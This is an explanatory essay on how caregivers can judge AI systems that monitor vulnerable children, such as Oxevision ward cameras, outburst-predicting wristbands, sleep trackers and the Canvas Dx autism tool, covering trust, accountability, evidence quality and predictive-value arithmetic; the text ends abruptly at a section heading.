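# Trust and accountability when caregivers rely on AI to monitor vulnerable children's behaviour

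## What these systems do and why caregivers have to trust them

Hospitals, psychiatric wards and families use software to monitor children through cameras, wearables or other sensors. The software infers a child's behaviour or state and reports it to a caregiver, meaning any parent, guardian, nurse, support worker or clinician who looks after the child and acts on the output. Some systems warn of a seizure or an outburst of aggression. Others track where a child goes or estimate whether a newborn is in pain. Caregivers can rarely check more than a fraction of what the software reports, and the child is often too young, ill or distressed to correct a mistake.

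A nurse on a night shift in an adolescent psychiatric ward might be caring for a fifteen-year-old with a history of self-harm. The girl is in bed, and her care plan requires an observation (a required staff check, done at set intervals or continuously) every fifteen minutes. Six minutes after the last one, a tablet in the ward office plays the word "alert" and shows her room number. The nurse opens the room on the screen and sees fifteen seconds of blurred video, in which a figure moves about near the bathroom door, before the picture closes. The girl may be going to the toilet or pacing because she is desperate, and the nurse can't tell which from the video. Going in could upset her when she had nearly settled, but staying out means relying on a blurred view of a moving figure.

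The scene is invented, but the equipment in it is real and common in England. It is Oxevision, a bedroom camera from the company Oxehealth. The company and the camera are both now called LIO, according to an update to Stop Oxevision's campaign document *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings*. CNTW's *What is Oxevision?*, a patient leaflet from the Cumbria, Northumberland, Tyne and Wear NHS Foundation Trust (a public body that runs health services in part of England), describes the spoken "alert", the room on the screen and the fifteen seconds of blurred film. Half of England's mental health trusts have used the system, according to data in LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined*, a news report on the Lampard Inquiry into deaths of mental health patients in Essex. The patients include children as well as adults, according to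 a newspaper investigation cited in the campaign group's note Big Brother Watch's *i News* (2023).

Whether the nurse has to go in depends partly on her employer. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025), a reply to a public information request, includes the procedure for the trust's adult wards. One designated member of staff answers the alerts on each shift, and staff may look at the blurred image first but must also check the patient in person. The Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's page for patients, *About LIO (formerly Oxehealth)*, is more loosely worded. Under that wording, someone will check on the patient's safety after an alert and come straight to the room if the check shows a need for help, so looking at the clip could count as the check.

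Priya Singh, a solicitor at a firm that represents bereaved families, argues in Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* that seeing a patient move around on video is not enough, because somebody has to go in and ask whether the patient is distressed. Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* reports that Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died on an Essex ward after staff failed to check on her adequately, and that her Oxevision monitor was on mute.

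### The main kinds of system

Ward cameras are one kind of monitoring system among several.

| System | What it senses | What it infers | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward bedroom camera | Infrared video | Place in the room, movement or stillness, a second person; pulse and breathing on request | Ward staff |
| Wristband for outbursts | Skin conductance, pulse, motion | Chance of aggression in the next few minutes | Ward staff or parent |
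| Seizure wearable | Motion, sometimes pulse and skin conductance | A convulsive seizure under way | Parent, often at night |
| Home camera or location watch | Video and sound, or satellite position | Waking, crying, leaving a permitted area | Parent |
| Video-based autism assessment | Short recordings of the child | Likelihood that the child is autistic | Clinician making a diagnosis |
| Infant pain software | Video of the face, sometimes the cry | A pain score | Neonatal nurse |

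People can easily overestimate what the ward camera does. The systematic review *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* describes a wall-mounted camera in a housing with no point from which a patient could hang a ligature. The Essex Partnership trust (EPUT) says the camera's purposes include reducing self-harm, identifying long stays in bathrooms and blind spots, and disturbing patients less at night. According to CNTW, another trust, the camera does not cover the toilet, so an alert about a long bathroom stay is an inference from the patient's failure to reappear. Staff there check pulse and breathing only at certain times and get no alerts about either. A parent at CNTW who hears that the camera measures breathing might well assume, wrongly, that it would sound an alarm if breathing stopped.

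Predicting outbursts is still at the research stage. In *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior*, Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2023) tried to predict aggression three minutes before it began, using wearable sensors on 70 autistic young people in four psychiatric hospitals. Other groups have tried wristbands for other conditions. The review *Non-Invasive Wearables in Pediatric Healthcare* describes a study in which 18 participants aged 8 to 16, nine of them with obsessive–compulsive disorder, wore a wrist sensor for eight weeks to test whether its signals predicted symptoms.

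Caregivers can find out whether the software was right much more reliably for some systems in the table than for others. A parent who runs to a bedroom after a seizure alert will usually see either a seizure or a sleeping child. A nurse who gets a warning of aggression, sits with the boy and sees no aggression has learned almost nothing, because the alert may have been false or she may have calmed him. An autism assessment can be checked months later, when specialists finish their own. A newborn can't report pain, so the software's pain score can be compared only with the judgement of other adults looking at the same face.

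### From sensor to action

A single alert shows how the parts connect. Oxehealth's *Oxevision is a tool that helps staff care for patients more safely* lists a "No Activity" alert, which goes off when the software detects no activity in an occupied room for a prolonged time. The sensor is the infrared camera. The software reduces the camera's images to features, which are measurements such as whether somebody is in the room and how much is moving. It uses these features to calculate a score, a single number for how closely the situation resembles the event of interest. For stillness, the score can be as simple as the minutes since the last movement.

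The system sends an alert, a message that something may need attention, when the score reaches a set threshold. Below that threshold, the caregiver receives no alert. At the company's demonstration for Channel 4 News, a screen showed the beds in green, yellow or red depending on the alert. After an alert, a nurse may or may not open the clip and walk to the room.

Somebody has to choose how long a child must be still before the system alerts staff. A short threshold sends staff to check on every child who sleeps soundly, but a long one delays help for a child who has lost consciousness, since a deep sleeper and an unconscious child can look much the same in the images. A nurse who does not know the threshold cannot tell how long a child had already been still when the tablet sounded.

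Where a clock will not do, engineers fit the score to past cases. *Approaches for Predicting the Occurrence of Challenging Behaviors*, a narrative review, describes a study in which Goodwin and colleagues put wristbands on 20 autistic young people. The wristbands recorded skin conductance (which rises with sweating), the intervals between heartbeats, blood volume pulse and acceleration. From three minutes of these signals a model predicted aggression one minute ahead. The method was logistic regression, which was also the best performer for Imbiriba and colleagues. It turns features x₁ to xₙ into a probability p:

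p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The weights b come from earlier recordings with known episodes of aggression. If a feature's weight is positive, a higher value of that feature raises p. The threshold at which the system alerts a nurse must be chosen separately. With a threshold of p = 0.3, a wristband would catch more outbursts than at 0.7 but would also raise more false alarms.

The usefulness of alerts is usually measured by positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. This share depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the children and time periods monitored. With the same wristband and threshold, a larger share of alerts will be false for a child who has one outburst a month than for a child who has several a day.

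The research does not support reading the features as feelings. Heart rate and its variability change with exercise and sleep as well as emotion, as *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* points out. Peaks in skin conductance are even harder to interpret. In a study of 60 autistic participants by Greenlee and colleagues, summarised in the scoping review *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents*, more frequent peaks were associated with better responsiveness and less negative mood, while higher peaks were associated with less adaptive behaviour. A caregiver who took every peak as a sign of distress would therefore conclude the opposite of what is true for some children.

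Sensors can also fail, and a model trained on two motion sensors can lose much of its accuracy when one does, as *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) illustrates. Oxevision cannot measure pulse and breathing while the patient moves, so North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust has staff try again after two minutes. If two attempts give no breathing rate for a patient who is still, staff must go to the room. That rule seems sensible because a tired person might otherwise respond to a missing reading by waiting instead of checking on the patient.

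### Why caregivers depend on output they cannot check

Nobody can watch a child all the time, and a parent at home has to sleep. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology* reports that staff in high-secure hospitals for adults mostly look through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, and can miss incidents or a decline in health between checks. Checking more often has drawbacks too, because the same study links repeated in-person checks of vital signs with insomnia and agitation.

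The software monitors patients between checks without adding another person to watch them. TEWV's *Oxehealth Procedure* (2024) describes real-time alerts based on continuous safety monitoring, but the trust's page for patients warns that staff cannot monitor all their activity. Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room* explains that the system is not a constant video feed. Between checks, the nurse learns what happens in the room only if a score crosses a threshold.

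She also can't inspect the model. A specialist can read the weights of a logistic regression, but software that interprets video may contain millions of parameters, none of which are visible in a coloured square on a tablet. Checking the output afterwards is hard too. At TEWV the clear footage is automatically deleted after 24 hours, and staff who want it for a safety review must request it from the company before then. A nurse therefore sees the alerts but may never learn of the events that should have triggered one, so she judges how well the system works from a biased sample.

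Caregivers can ask an adult patient what is wrong, but many of these children cannot answer. *Wearable Biosensors in Youth With Autism With High Behavioral Acuity* explains that autistic young people who speak little may be unable to report pain or distress, so caregivers have to infer it. Watching more closely does not always help, because some autistic children's outward expression does not match their inner arousal. *Beyond the Outburst* uses this finding to argue for physiological sensors. The mismatch is the best argument for the wristband, but it also makes the wristband's readings hard to contradict. If the child looks calm and the score is high, the caregiver has to decide which to believe, and the child may not be able to say which is right. Chng, Tern and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in AI for child health*, add that children are less likely than adults to notice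 when something has gone wrong with the system.

Finally, caregivers decide for somebody else. A parent or guardian normally consents to the use of an AI device on a child. Older children who understand enough can sometimes consent for themselves. Younger ones can give or withhold assent, meaning their own agreement, which adults should seek even where the law leaves the decision to them. A parent who puts a seizure band on a six-year-old accepts on the child's behalf the risk that it is faulty.

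### Trusting the system and trusting the nurse

Trust, in the broad sense useful for judging technology, is willingness to depend on a person or system while exposed to harm if it fails. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not one trusts it. A nurse alone on a corridor may distrust a monitoring tablet but still rely on it because she has no colleague to send to check on the children.

A caregiver's trust in the system is separate from the child's and family's trust in the caregiver, and either can fail without the other. Channel 4 News interviewed an NHS worker, under the name Loretta, who had raised concerns about Oxevision at work and later became a patient herself. She says staff used the camera in her care although she refused consent, and that she moved her mattress into the shower to sleep out of its view. Even a perfectly accurate system would not have helped her. Parents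 can also fully trust a kind and competent nurse without knowing that the nurse relies on a camera that nobody tested on children.

Philosophers have long argued about whether a nurse can be said to trust a tablet. Much of the argument starts from Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of goodwill. Relying on something does not require this. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier's account fits a children's ward unusually well because she objected to theories that modelled trust on contracts between equals, and gave a central place to an infant's trust in a parent, who has nearly all the power.

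Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), applies this kind of distinction to software. He divides theories of trust into three kinds. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have goodwill, and normative accounts require it to be able to bear responsibility. AI meets neither requirement because it has no emotions and cannot answer for what it does. Rational accounts require only a well-founded prediction that the other party will perform. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust. He is criticising the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for "trustworthy" systems, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, as Mamun and colleagues summarise them. Ryan also worries that calling software trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

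Joshua Hatherley similarly argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, so the more patients have to rely on them, the less trust there may be between patient and clinician. For the girl on the ward, the concern is that she now depends for most of the night on a camera, which cannot care about her as a nurse could.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò answered Hatherley in *Trust Does Not Need to Be Human* (2021). They propose that trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control of whatever makes it trustworthy, which doesn't require the machine to have goodwill. This seems right as a description, since people do stop checking. But it gives no reason to think they should stop, and relying on an AI this way may be dangerous on a ward at night.

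Another reply is that trust belongs with the people and institutions behind the system. Philip Nickel, in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that clinicians who trust an AI application give it discretionary authority over a medical question, and that practitioners who invite this trust take on commitments by doing so. Baier allowed for this idea, since she included artificial persons such as firms among the parties we trust. A hospital can promise to look after a child, and a parent can rightly feel betrayed if it does not. On this view, Ryan and Hatherley are right about the camera, but the parent can still trust the people and institutions behind it.

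Somebody has to accept the commitment, and this is the weak point. When Channel 4 News asked LIO Health's head of patient safety, Laura Couzens, whether the company followed up on how hospitals handled consent, she replied that it makes the technology and does not tell organisations how to use it. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust states in its procedure that staff remain responsible and must use clinical judgement at all times. Each position is defensible on its own, but together they leave much of the responsibility with the nurse, who designed neither the sensor nor the threshold. The review *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence in pediatric medicine* calls for frameworks that divide responsibility among developers, institutions and clinicians, and treats this as part of the basis for parents' trust.

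Baier also suggested a test that applies to families. Trust is morally unsound, roughly, if it would not survive each party learning what the other is relying on. Suppose that parents feel easy about a ward because they believe a nurse looks in on their daughter every fifteen minutes, but the nurse has been looking at a tablet instead. If learning this would end their confidence, their trust depended on a misunderstanding, even if nothing ever went wrong.

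The verbal dispute matters less to a caregiver than one might expect, because whichever side is correct, she needs evidence about how the software performs and a commitment from people who can be held to it. The aim is calibrated trust in the software, meaning trust that matches how reliable it is for this child and this task. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Chng and colleagues hold that no one should ever completely trust an AI-enabled medical device, which is sound but does not tell a nurse how much trust is enough.

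### What paediatric ethics asks for

Because the child can do little to protect herself, writers on paediatric ethics want the software to have safeguards that do not depend on her. Chng and colleagues searched the literature, found no comprehensive guidance on medical AI for children, and compiled the Pediatrics EthicAl Recommendations List for AI (PEARL-AI). This checklist is based on UNICEF policy guidance, and users mark each item as complete, partial, absent or not applicable.

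Several PEARL-AI items address the weaknesses in the nurse's position. They call for human oversight by people with the time, skill, information and authority to notice and correct the system's errors. Clinicians, parents and children should get an explanation, meaning information that lets them understand what the system does or why it produced an output, and developers should prefer models that people can interpret. Families and staff should have an accessible way to report and escalate concerns. This partly provides contestability, which is a practical way to dispute an output, a decision based on it or the monitoring itself, and to have it changed. The accompanying article also calls for redress after harm, and for accountability that does not make individual clinicians answer for a system's failures. Accountability here means the duty of an identified person or body to give reasons for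 what happened and to bear consequences.

The PEARL-AI paper grades the evidence for its recommendations as Level C (published expert opinion), because its search found no randomised or large non-randomised trials of AI in children's healthcare. PEARL-AI is therefore a reasoned list of what ought to help, and nobody has shown that wards which follow it keep children safer.

In *Toward governance of artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, Richter, Holmes and colleagues (2025) counted 189 submissions approved by the US Food and Drug Administration with an explicit indication for children. About 80% were in radiology, and only 8.7% were for monitoring of any kind. They propose asking whether a system is true, good and wise. "True" covers representative data, testing in the setting where staff will use the system, and openness about its limits. "Good" covers benefit, privacy, fairness,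 and consent or assent suited to the child's stage of development. "Wise" covers governance over time, including what they call algorithmovigilance, which means continuing to check for declining performance after a hospital starts using the system.

They also observe that many tools are not formally regulated and need to be held accountable in some other way. Home cameras and location watches sold as consumer goods are likely examples, and a parent who buys one may have no hospital procedure, designated colleague or safety team to turn to.

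## Checking that a system was tested on children like this one

Parents who buy a monitoring device for home use have to judge the evidence for it themselves, and a ward manager with a sales brochure may be little better placed. Both can learn a lot by checking six things in order: what the system is for and at what ages, which children were in the test data, how anyone established what those children were really doing, whether the developers excluded the test children from the training data, whether another site has repeated the result, and whether anyone measured outcomes for the children as well as the software's accuracy.

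### The checks and how they fail

The intended use and age range should be in the instructions. Canvas Dx, software from the company Cognoa that helps clinicians diagnose autism, is for children of 18 to 72 months whose caregiver or clinician suspects a developmental delay. Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, excluded children with conditions for which Cognoa does not consider the device reliable, including epilepsy, deafness, blindness, Fragile X syndrome and a history of neglect. A four-year-old with epilepsy is the right age, but this evidence does not cover them. Purpose also matters, since tests of how well a wristband counts hours of sleep are not evidence that it can detect a seizure.

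A system can perform well on average but poorly for some of the children it was tested on. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the main trial of Canvas Dx, in which a positive result was correct for 51 of 58 boys (88%) but only 12 of 20 girls (60%). The 95% confidence intervals overlap (77% to 95% for boys and 36% to 81% for girls), and the paper reports no significant difference by sex. But with so few girls, the trial could easily have missed a real difference, so a girl's parents can't assume that the boys' figure applies to her.

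In 2023, Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues published ACCEPT-AI, a set of recommendations for using children's data in AI research. The letters stand for age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data, and technological considerations. Clear reporting of age is the most useful of these for a caregiver checking the evidence. A developer who combines data from toddlers and teenagers, or from children and adults, can publish a single accuracy figure that is wrong for every group.

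A system's accuracy is how often it agrees with a label, which is a record of what the child was supposedly doing. Parents' records are convenient but unreliable. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Most kids don't get enough sleep* (2026) describes a study of more than 100 primary-school children who wore wrist devices for a week. Parents estimated that their children spent under five minutes awake in bed, but the devices recorded 38. Software trained on the parents' figures would count most of that wakefulness as sleep, and would still score well in any test that used those figures as the truth.

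Thelagathoti, Redrowthu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Framework for Refining Infant Daytime Sleep–Wake Labels*, tried to repair this kind of label for infants. They refined the sleep records computationally, trained models on the result and reached an accuracy of up to about 96%. Since that figure measures agreement with the refined labels, it does not show how often the baby was really asleep. Similar caution applies to software that rates a story task for signs of insecure attachment in children aged 5 to 9. *The Use and Potential of Artificial Intelligence for Supporting Clinical Observation*, a video summary from the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health, reports concordance of over 80% for this software. Concordance is agreement with another rating, which may itself be wrong.

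Labelling errors do the most damage when annotators misread a whole group of children. In the Canvas Dx trial, caregivers of 125 of the 425 children listed rocking, spinning or hand flapping among their concerns. Many autistic children move like this when they are content or excited. If annotators who have never met the children label such movement as distress, the mistake will be in both the training data and the test data, and the developer will report high accuracy for a system that keeps sending staff to happy children. Collecting more data labelled the same way won't help. Someone who knows each child has to check a sample of the labels, with the child's help where possible.

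The test should also use children whose recordings were not used in training. Suppose ten children each provide 100 one-minute recordings, and a developer shuffles all 1,000 and sets aside 200 for the test. On average, each child then has 80 recordings in training and 20 in the test. The model can do well by learning that one boy's pulse is always high, or that one girl was asleep a minute earlier, but neither fact helps with a new child. The developer can prevent this by putting all of a child's recordings in either training or the test. A paper should state which method the developer used, because "80% for training and 20% for testing" could describe either.

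A result from one place may depend on its equipment, patients or staff's labelling habits, so it needs to be repeated elsewhere. Early figures for Canvas Dx were much better than later ones. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that Cognoa's early research classified autism with 99.9% accuracy using 7 of the 93 items in a standard interview that specialists already use to diagnose autism. When the company moved to short questionnaires and home videos and tested them at 14 sites, the device gave a definite answer for fewer than a third of the children. Wang, Luo and Wen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, note that studies in this field differ in their data, models and validation methods, so a reader cannot rank products by published accuracy alone.

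A system can pass all these checks and still not help a child, because a correct alert may come too late or lead staff to do only what they would have done anyway. To show a benefit, a study must follow what happens to the children and compare them with others who did not have the system. The literature search behind the PEARL-AI checklist showed that such studies are very rare.

### A sleep model trained on children

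Wrist sensors often record lying still as sleep. *Preventive circadian medicine* cites a comparison of seven consumer sleep trackers, which detected about 93% of sleep but only 18% to 54% of wakefulness. If a child lay awake for 38 minutes, a tracker in that range would record about 7 to 20 of those minutes as time awake.

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia built a model to reduce this error in children, according to *Is Your Child Really Sleeping?*, a press report from Parenting Patch. *The Sleep-Wake Classification Performance of Pediatric-Trained Machine Learning Algorithms*, a preprint with the same design, reports that 65 children aged 5.3 to 17.7 spent a night in a sleep laboratory with a motion sensor on the non-dominant wrist while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Physicians used the brain recordings to score each half-minute as sleep or wakefulness, which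 is a far better label than a parent's estimate. The researchers trained seven models on data from 64 children, tested them on the remaining child, and repeated this until every child had been the test case.

The best model was a long short-term memory network, a type that carries information forward from earlier in a sequence. It correctly marked 88% of sleep and 83% of wakefulness. The researchers report the average of these, called balanced accuracy, as 0.85. Balanced accuracy is more informative than plain accuracy because the children were asleep for 74.4% of the recorded time, so software that marked every half-minute as sleep would be right that often without detecting any wakefulness.

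The errors partly cancel over a whole night. The 560.1 hours of recordings come to about 517 minutes per child, of which some 385 were sleep and 132 wakefulness. At the reported error rates, the model would mark 17% of the wakefulness as sleep and 12% of the sleep as wakefulness:

error in total sleep ≈ (0.17 × 132) − (0.12 × 385) ≈ −24 minutes

That is close to the average underestimate of 25 minutes that the researchers report. A total can therefore be off by less than half an hour even when the model has misclassified more than an hour of the night. A doctor who wants to know how long a child takes to fall asleep needs the timing as well as the total. The devices in the study of parents' estimates could have erred in either direction, so that study's figure of 38 minutes is not exact either.

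The model also beat a classifier trained on adults and the scoring methods in GGIR, a software package for motion-sensor data. This result is a good reason to test sleep software on children before using it on them. It is weaker evidence of how much training on children's data helped, because the adult-trained classifier was a different type of model, a random forest. The child-trained model also had the advantage of learning from recordings made the same way as the test recordings. A cleaner comparison would train the same type of model on each age group and test both at a new hospital.

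The result may not apply to a particular child, because an average for ages 5 to 17 could hide poor performance among the youngest. Some related work is narrower still. *Performance of an automated sleep scoring approach for actigraphy data* tested three of GGIR's algorithms in the laboratory on 30 typically developing children aged 8 to 16, so parents of an autistic child who moves a lot in bed can learn little from it. Parenting Patch adds that sleep is messier at home than in a laboratory, with naps, restless nights and sensors that slip off, and that the researchers want more testing before wide use.

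### Canvas Dx and the children who get no answer

Canvas Dx combines three sources of information. A caregiver answers a questionnaire on a phone and uploads two short home videos, trained analysts score the videos, and a clinician answers further questions. The software feeds the answers and scores into gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The result is positive for autism, negative or indeterminate.

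The software abstains, meaning it gives no result, when the evidence is unclear. Broadly, it gives a positive result above a high threshold and a negative one below a low threshold, and abstains in between. Moving the thresholds further apart makes the definite results more accurate but leaves more children without one. Cognoa set the thresholds to keep positive predictive value above 65% and negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, above 85%, the minimums it had agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

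Megerian and colleagues enrolled 711 children in six US states in 2019 and 2020, and 425 completed the trial, which the pandemic interrupted. A specialist diagnosed each child without knowing the device's result, a second reviewed the case, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed in only 79% of cases, so even diagnoses made this carefully are quite uncertain.

The device gave a definite result for 31.8% of the children. Of the 122 who were autistic, 63 got a positive result, one got a negative result and 58 got no definite result. The paper's headline sensitivity of 98.4% is 63 out of the 64 autistic children who got a definite result. The same 63 are 51.6% of all the autistic children. The higher figure is useful to a clinician who already has a definite result, but the lower one is more relevant to parents deciding whether to go through the process, because they do not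 yet know whether their child will get an answer.

There is a good case for abstention. Specialists found at least one neurodevelopmental condition in 91% of the children who got no result, and a forced answer about a complicated child could easily be wrong. The 15 children with false positives all had some other developmental or behavioural condition, and for a third of them one specialist had diagnosed autism. But the paper overstates how much specificity (the share of non-autistic children who get a negative result) would fall without abstention. Its estimate of 18.5% counts every missing result as an error, when even a forced guess would sometimes have been right.

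Abstention disadvantages the children who are hardest to diagnose and may already have waited longest. Parents could also mistake "indeterminate" for "probably not autistic". In the trial, 58 of the 290 children without a result (one in five) were autistic.

Cognoa changed the thresholds in 2023 to produce more definite results. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of products authorised by the FDA, describes an analysis of 254 cases from ordinary use in which 63.0% of children got a definite result. Of these results, 92.4% of the positive ones and 97.6% of the negative ones were correct. Two smaller studies also report a higher share of definite results than the trial. Sohl and colleagues (2025) tried the device with primary care doctors in Missouri, and Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu used it in a specialist clinic in Washington, DC (*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic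 Tool*, 2026).

| Study | Children | Autistic | Definite results | Errors among definite results | Autistic children correctly identified | Had the diagnosing clinician seen the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megerian and colleagues | 425 | 29% | 31.8% | 16 of 135 | 63 of 122 | No |
| Sohl and colleagues | 80 | 60% | 52.5% | 0 of 42 | 40 of 48 | Yes |
| Resnik and colleagues | 28 | 68% | 78.6% | 2 of 22 | 16 of 19 | Yes |

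The new thresholds cannot explain the whole rise, because the Missouri study used the device before the change. Both later studies also had a much larger share of autistic children, and Megerian and colleagues had predicted fewer abstentions in such groups. A clinic that sees mostly mild or mixed developmental concerns should therefore not expect the Washington figure.

The perfect agreement in Missouri is also weaker evidence than it looks. The clinician who made the diagnosis had answered one of the device's questionnaires and then seen its result, so the study partly compared the clinician's judgement with itself. The device ruled out autism in only 2 of the 32 children who turned out not to have it, far too few to show that a negative result is reliable. Resnik and colleagues had only five non-autistic children with definite results, and their confidence interval for specificity was 37.6%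 to 96.4%. They acknowledge that specialists who had seen the result were not an independent check. Cognoa employees co-wrote the papers on both the original trial and the Missouri study, though a third party carried out the first analysis of the Missouri data.

Neither of the later studies measured whether children developed better as a result. Sohl and colleagues found an average of 39 days from enrolment to an autism diagnosis, compared with waits of 180 to 264 days at nearby specialist centres. But the comparison figures are published waiting times, and the doctors had already trained to diagnose autism in primary care, so they might have been nearly as quick without the device. In the Washington clinic, one clinician reported that the device confirmed a clinical impression without necessarily changing the diagnosis, and suggested it might be more useful to less specialised colleagues.

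### Whether bedroom cameras make wards safer

A ward that installs bedroom cameras needs to know whether they reduce harm to patients. The maker's count of 1,774 incidents in which its system assisted staff cannot show this, because there is no comparison group. If staff would have found 1,700 of those patients at the next check, in no worse a state, the cameras would have made a difference in 74 cases. If staff who relied on the screen also missed 100 incidents that they would have discovered by walking round, the cameras would have done more harm than good, and the count would still be 1,774. The count would also rise whenever another ward bought the system, whether or not the system worked.

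A useful comparison needs the rate of harm per occupied bed per day on wards with and without cameras. Comparing one ward before and after installation is easier but can mislead. Managers are likely to buy safety equipment after an unusually bad few months, and incidents usually fall after such a period even without new equipment. New staff or safer bathroom fittings may also arrive at the same time as the cameras. Installing the cameras ward by ward in a random order would deal with most of these problems, because the wards still waiting would serve as the comparison.

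The existing research falls well short of this. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review of surveillance technology on mental health wards, found insufficient evidence that it improves safety or saves money. A later meta-analysis pooled studies of Oxevision. According to the title of a statistical critique linked in Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between the cameras and four of five measures of patient safety.

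That objection is serious, but it does not prove that the cameras have no effect, because a small or noisy set of studies can miss a real one. The fifth measure needs caution as well. If the cameras did nothing and the five measures were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Measures from the same wards are rarely independent, so 23% is only a rough guide. Pooling also doesn't correct a bias that the studies share. If each study overstates the benefit because wards bought cameras after a bad spell, the pooled figure will overstate it too, and its margin of error will be misleadingly narrow.

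The dispute has reached the Lampard Inquiry, which took evidence from two biostatisticians and a consultant mental health nurse at its July 2026 hearings. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision and others had already asked it to recommend that, within three months, the Essex trust suspend the use of Oxevision in bedrooms, including on wards for children and young people, until the inquiry reports. Much depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Anyone who believes the cameras sometimes save a life will see a risk in switching them off without evidence of harm. Stop Oxevision regards the system as surveillance of people who are already vulnerable, and on that view the trust should have shown a benefit before installing it. This position seems stronger for a child who had little say in the matter, provided that staff replace the camera with in-person checks.

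This evidence is weakest for children. The evaluation in high-secure hospitals covered adults, and results from adult wards may not apply to children. A camera could plausibly prevent falls among frail older patients at night but make no difference to a fifteen-year-old who harms herself under a blanket.

### What regulatory clearance establishes

A regulator's clearance does not by itself tell a parent or a ward whether a system was tested on children like theirs. *Digital Mental Health* records that the FDA authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 and cleared it again in 2025. The 2021 decision used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 2025 decision used the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A 510(k) clearance may therefore involve no new trial in children.

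The first authorisation of Canvas Dx was based on solid evidence. Even the lower ends of the trial's confidence intervals, 70.3% for positive predictive value and 90.6% for negative predictive value, were above the agreed minimums. But the device met both minimums while leaving two-thirds of children without an answer. Clearance also applies only to the stated use. A regulator that clears a camera to measure pulse and breathing has not accepted a claim that the camera prevents self-harm.

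Few cleared systems are for monitoring children. Richter and colleagues counted 189 paediatric submissions, of which only about 16 were for monitoring. Even when a system is indicated for children, the indication does not show how many children took part in the tests or how old they were. A parent or hospital can look for these details in the FDA's published decision summaries or ask the maker. If neither source gives the ages of the children tested, it is safest to assume that nobody has tested the system on a child like theirs.

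## Working out what an alert or a silence tells you

A system that has passed these checks can still send mostly false alerts. A maker may truthfully report that a wristband detects 80% of outbursts, but a nurse who hears an alert needs to know how likely the alert is to be right. That depends on how often the child has outbursts as well as on the wristband.

### From accuracy to the chance that an alert is right

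Suppose a wristband either alerts staff or stays silent in each three-minute window. Its sensitivity is the share of windows before an outburst in which it sends an alert, and its specificity is the share of calm windows in which it stays silent. To apply either figure, a nurse would have to know whether an outburst was coming. She knows only whether the wristband has sent an alert, so she can use its positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, and its negative predictive value, which is the share of silences that are correct.

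These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. A boy wears the wristband for 1,000 windows (50 hours), and 50 of them come just before an outburst, a base rate of 5%. With sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the system sends an alert in 40 of those 50 windows and misses the other 10. It also sends false alerts in 190 of the 950 calm windows (20%). Only 40 of the 230 alerts are right, or about 17%. If the boy has a better month and the base rate falls to 1%, only about 4% of alerts are right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

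| In 1,000 windows | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | 190 | 198 |
| Missed outbursts | 10 | 2 |
| Correct silences | 760 | 792 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 17% | 4% |
| Share of silences that are right | 98.7% | 99.7% |

For any base rate π, sensitivity s and specificity t, the same counting gives:

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π))

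negative predictive value = t(1 − π) / (t(1 − π) + (1 − s)π)

A nurse can do the first sum in her head using odds. An alert multiplies the odds of an outburst by s / (1 − t), which here is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19 (17%), and odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99 (4%). She needs only a rough idea of how often the child has outbursts, which she may well know better than the maker does.

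### What studies of outburst prediction have found

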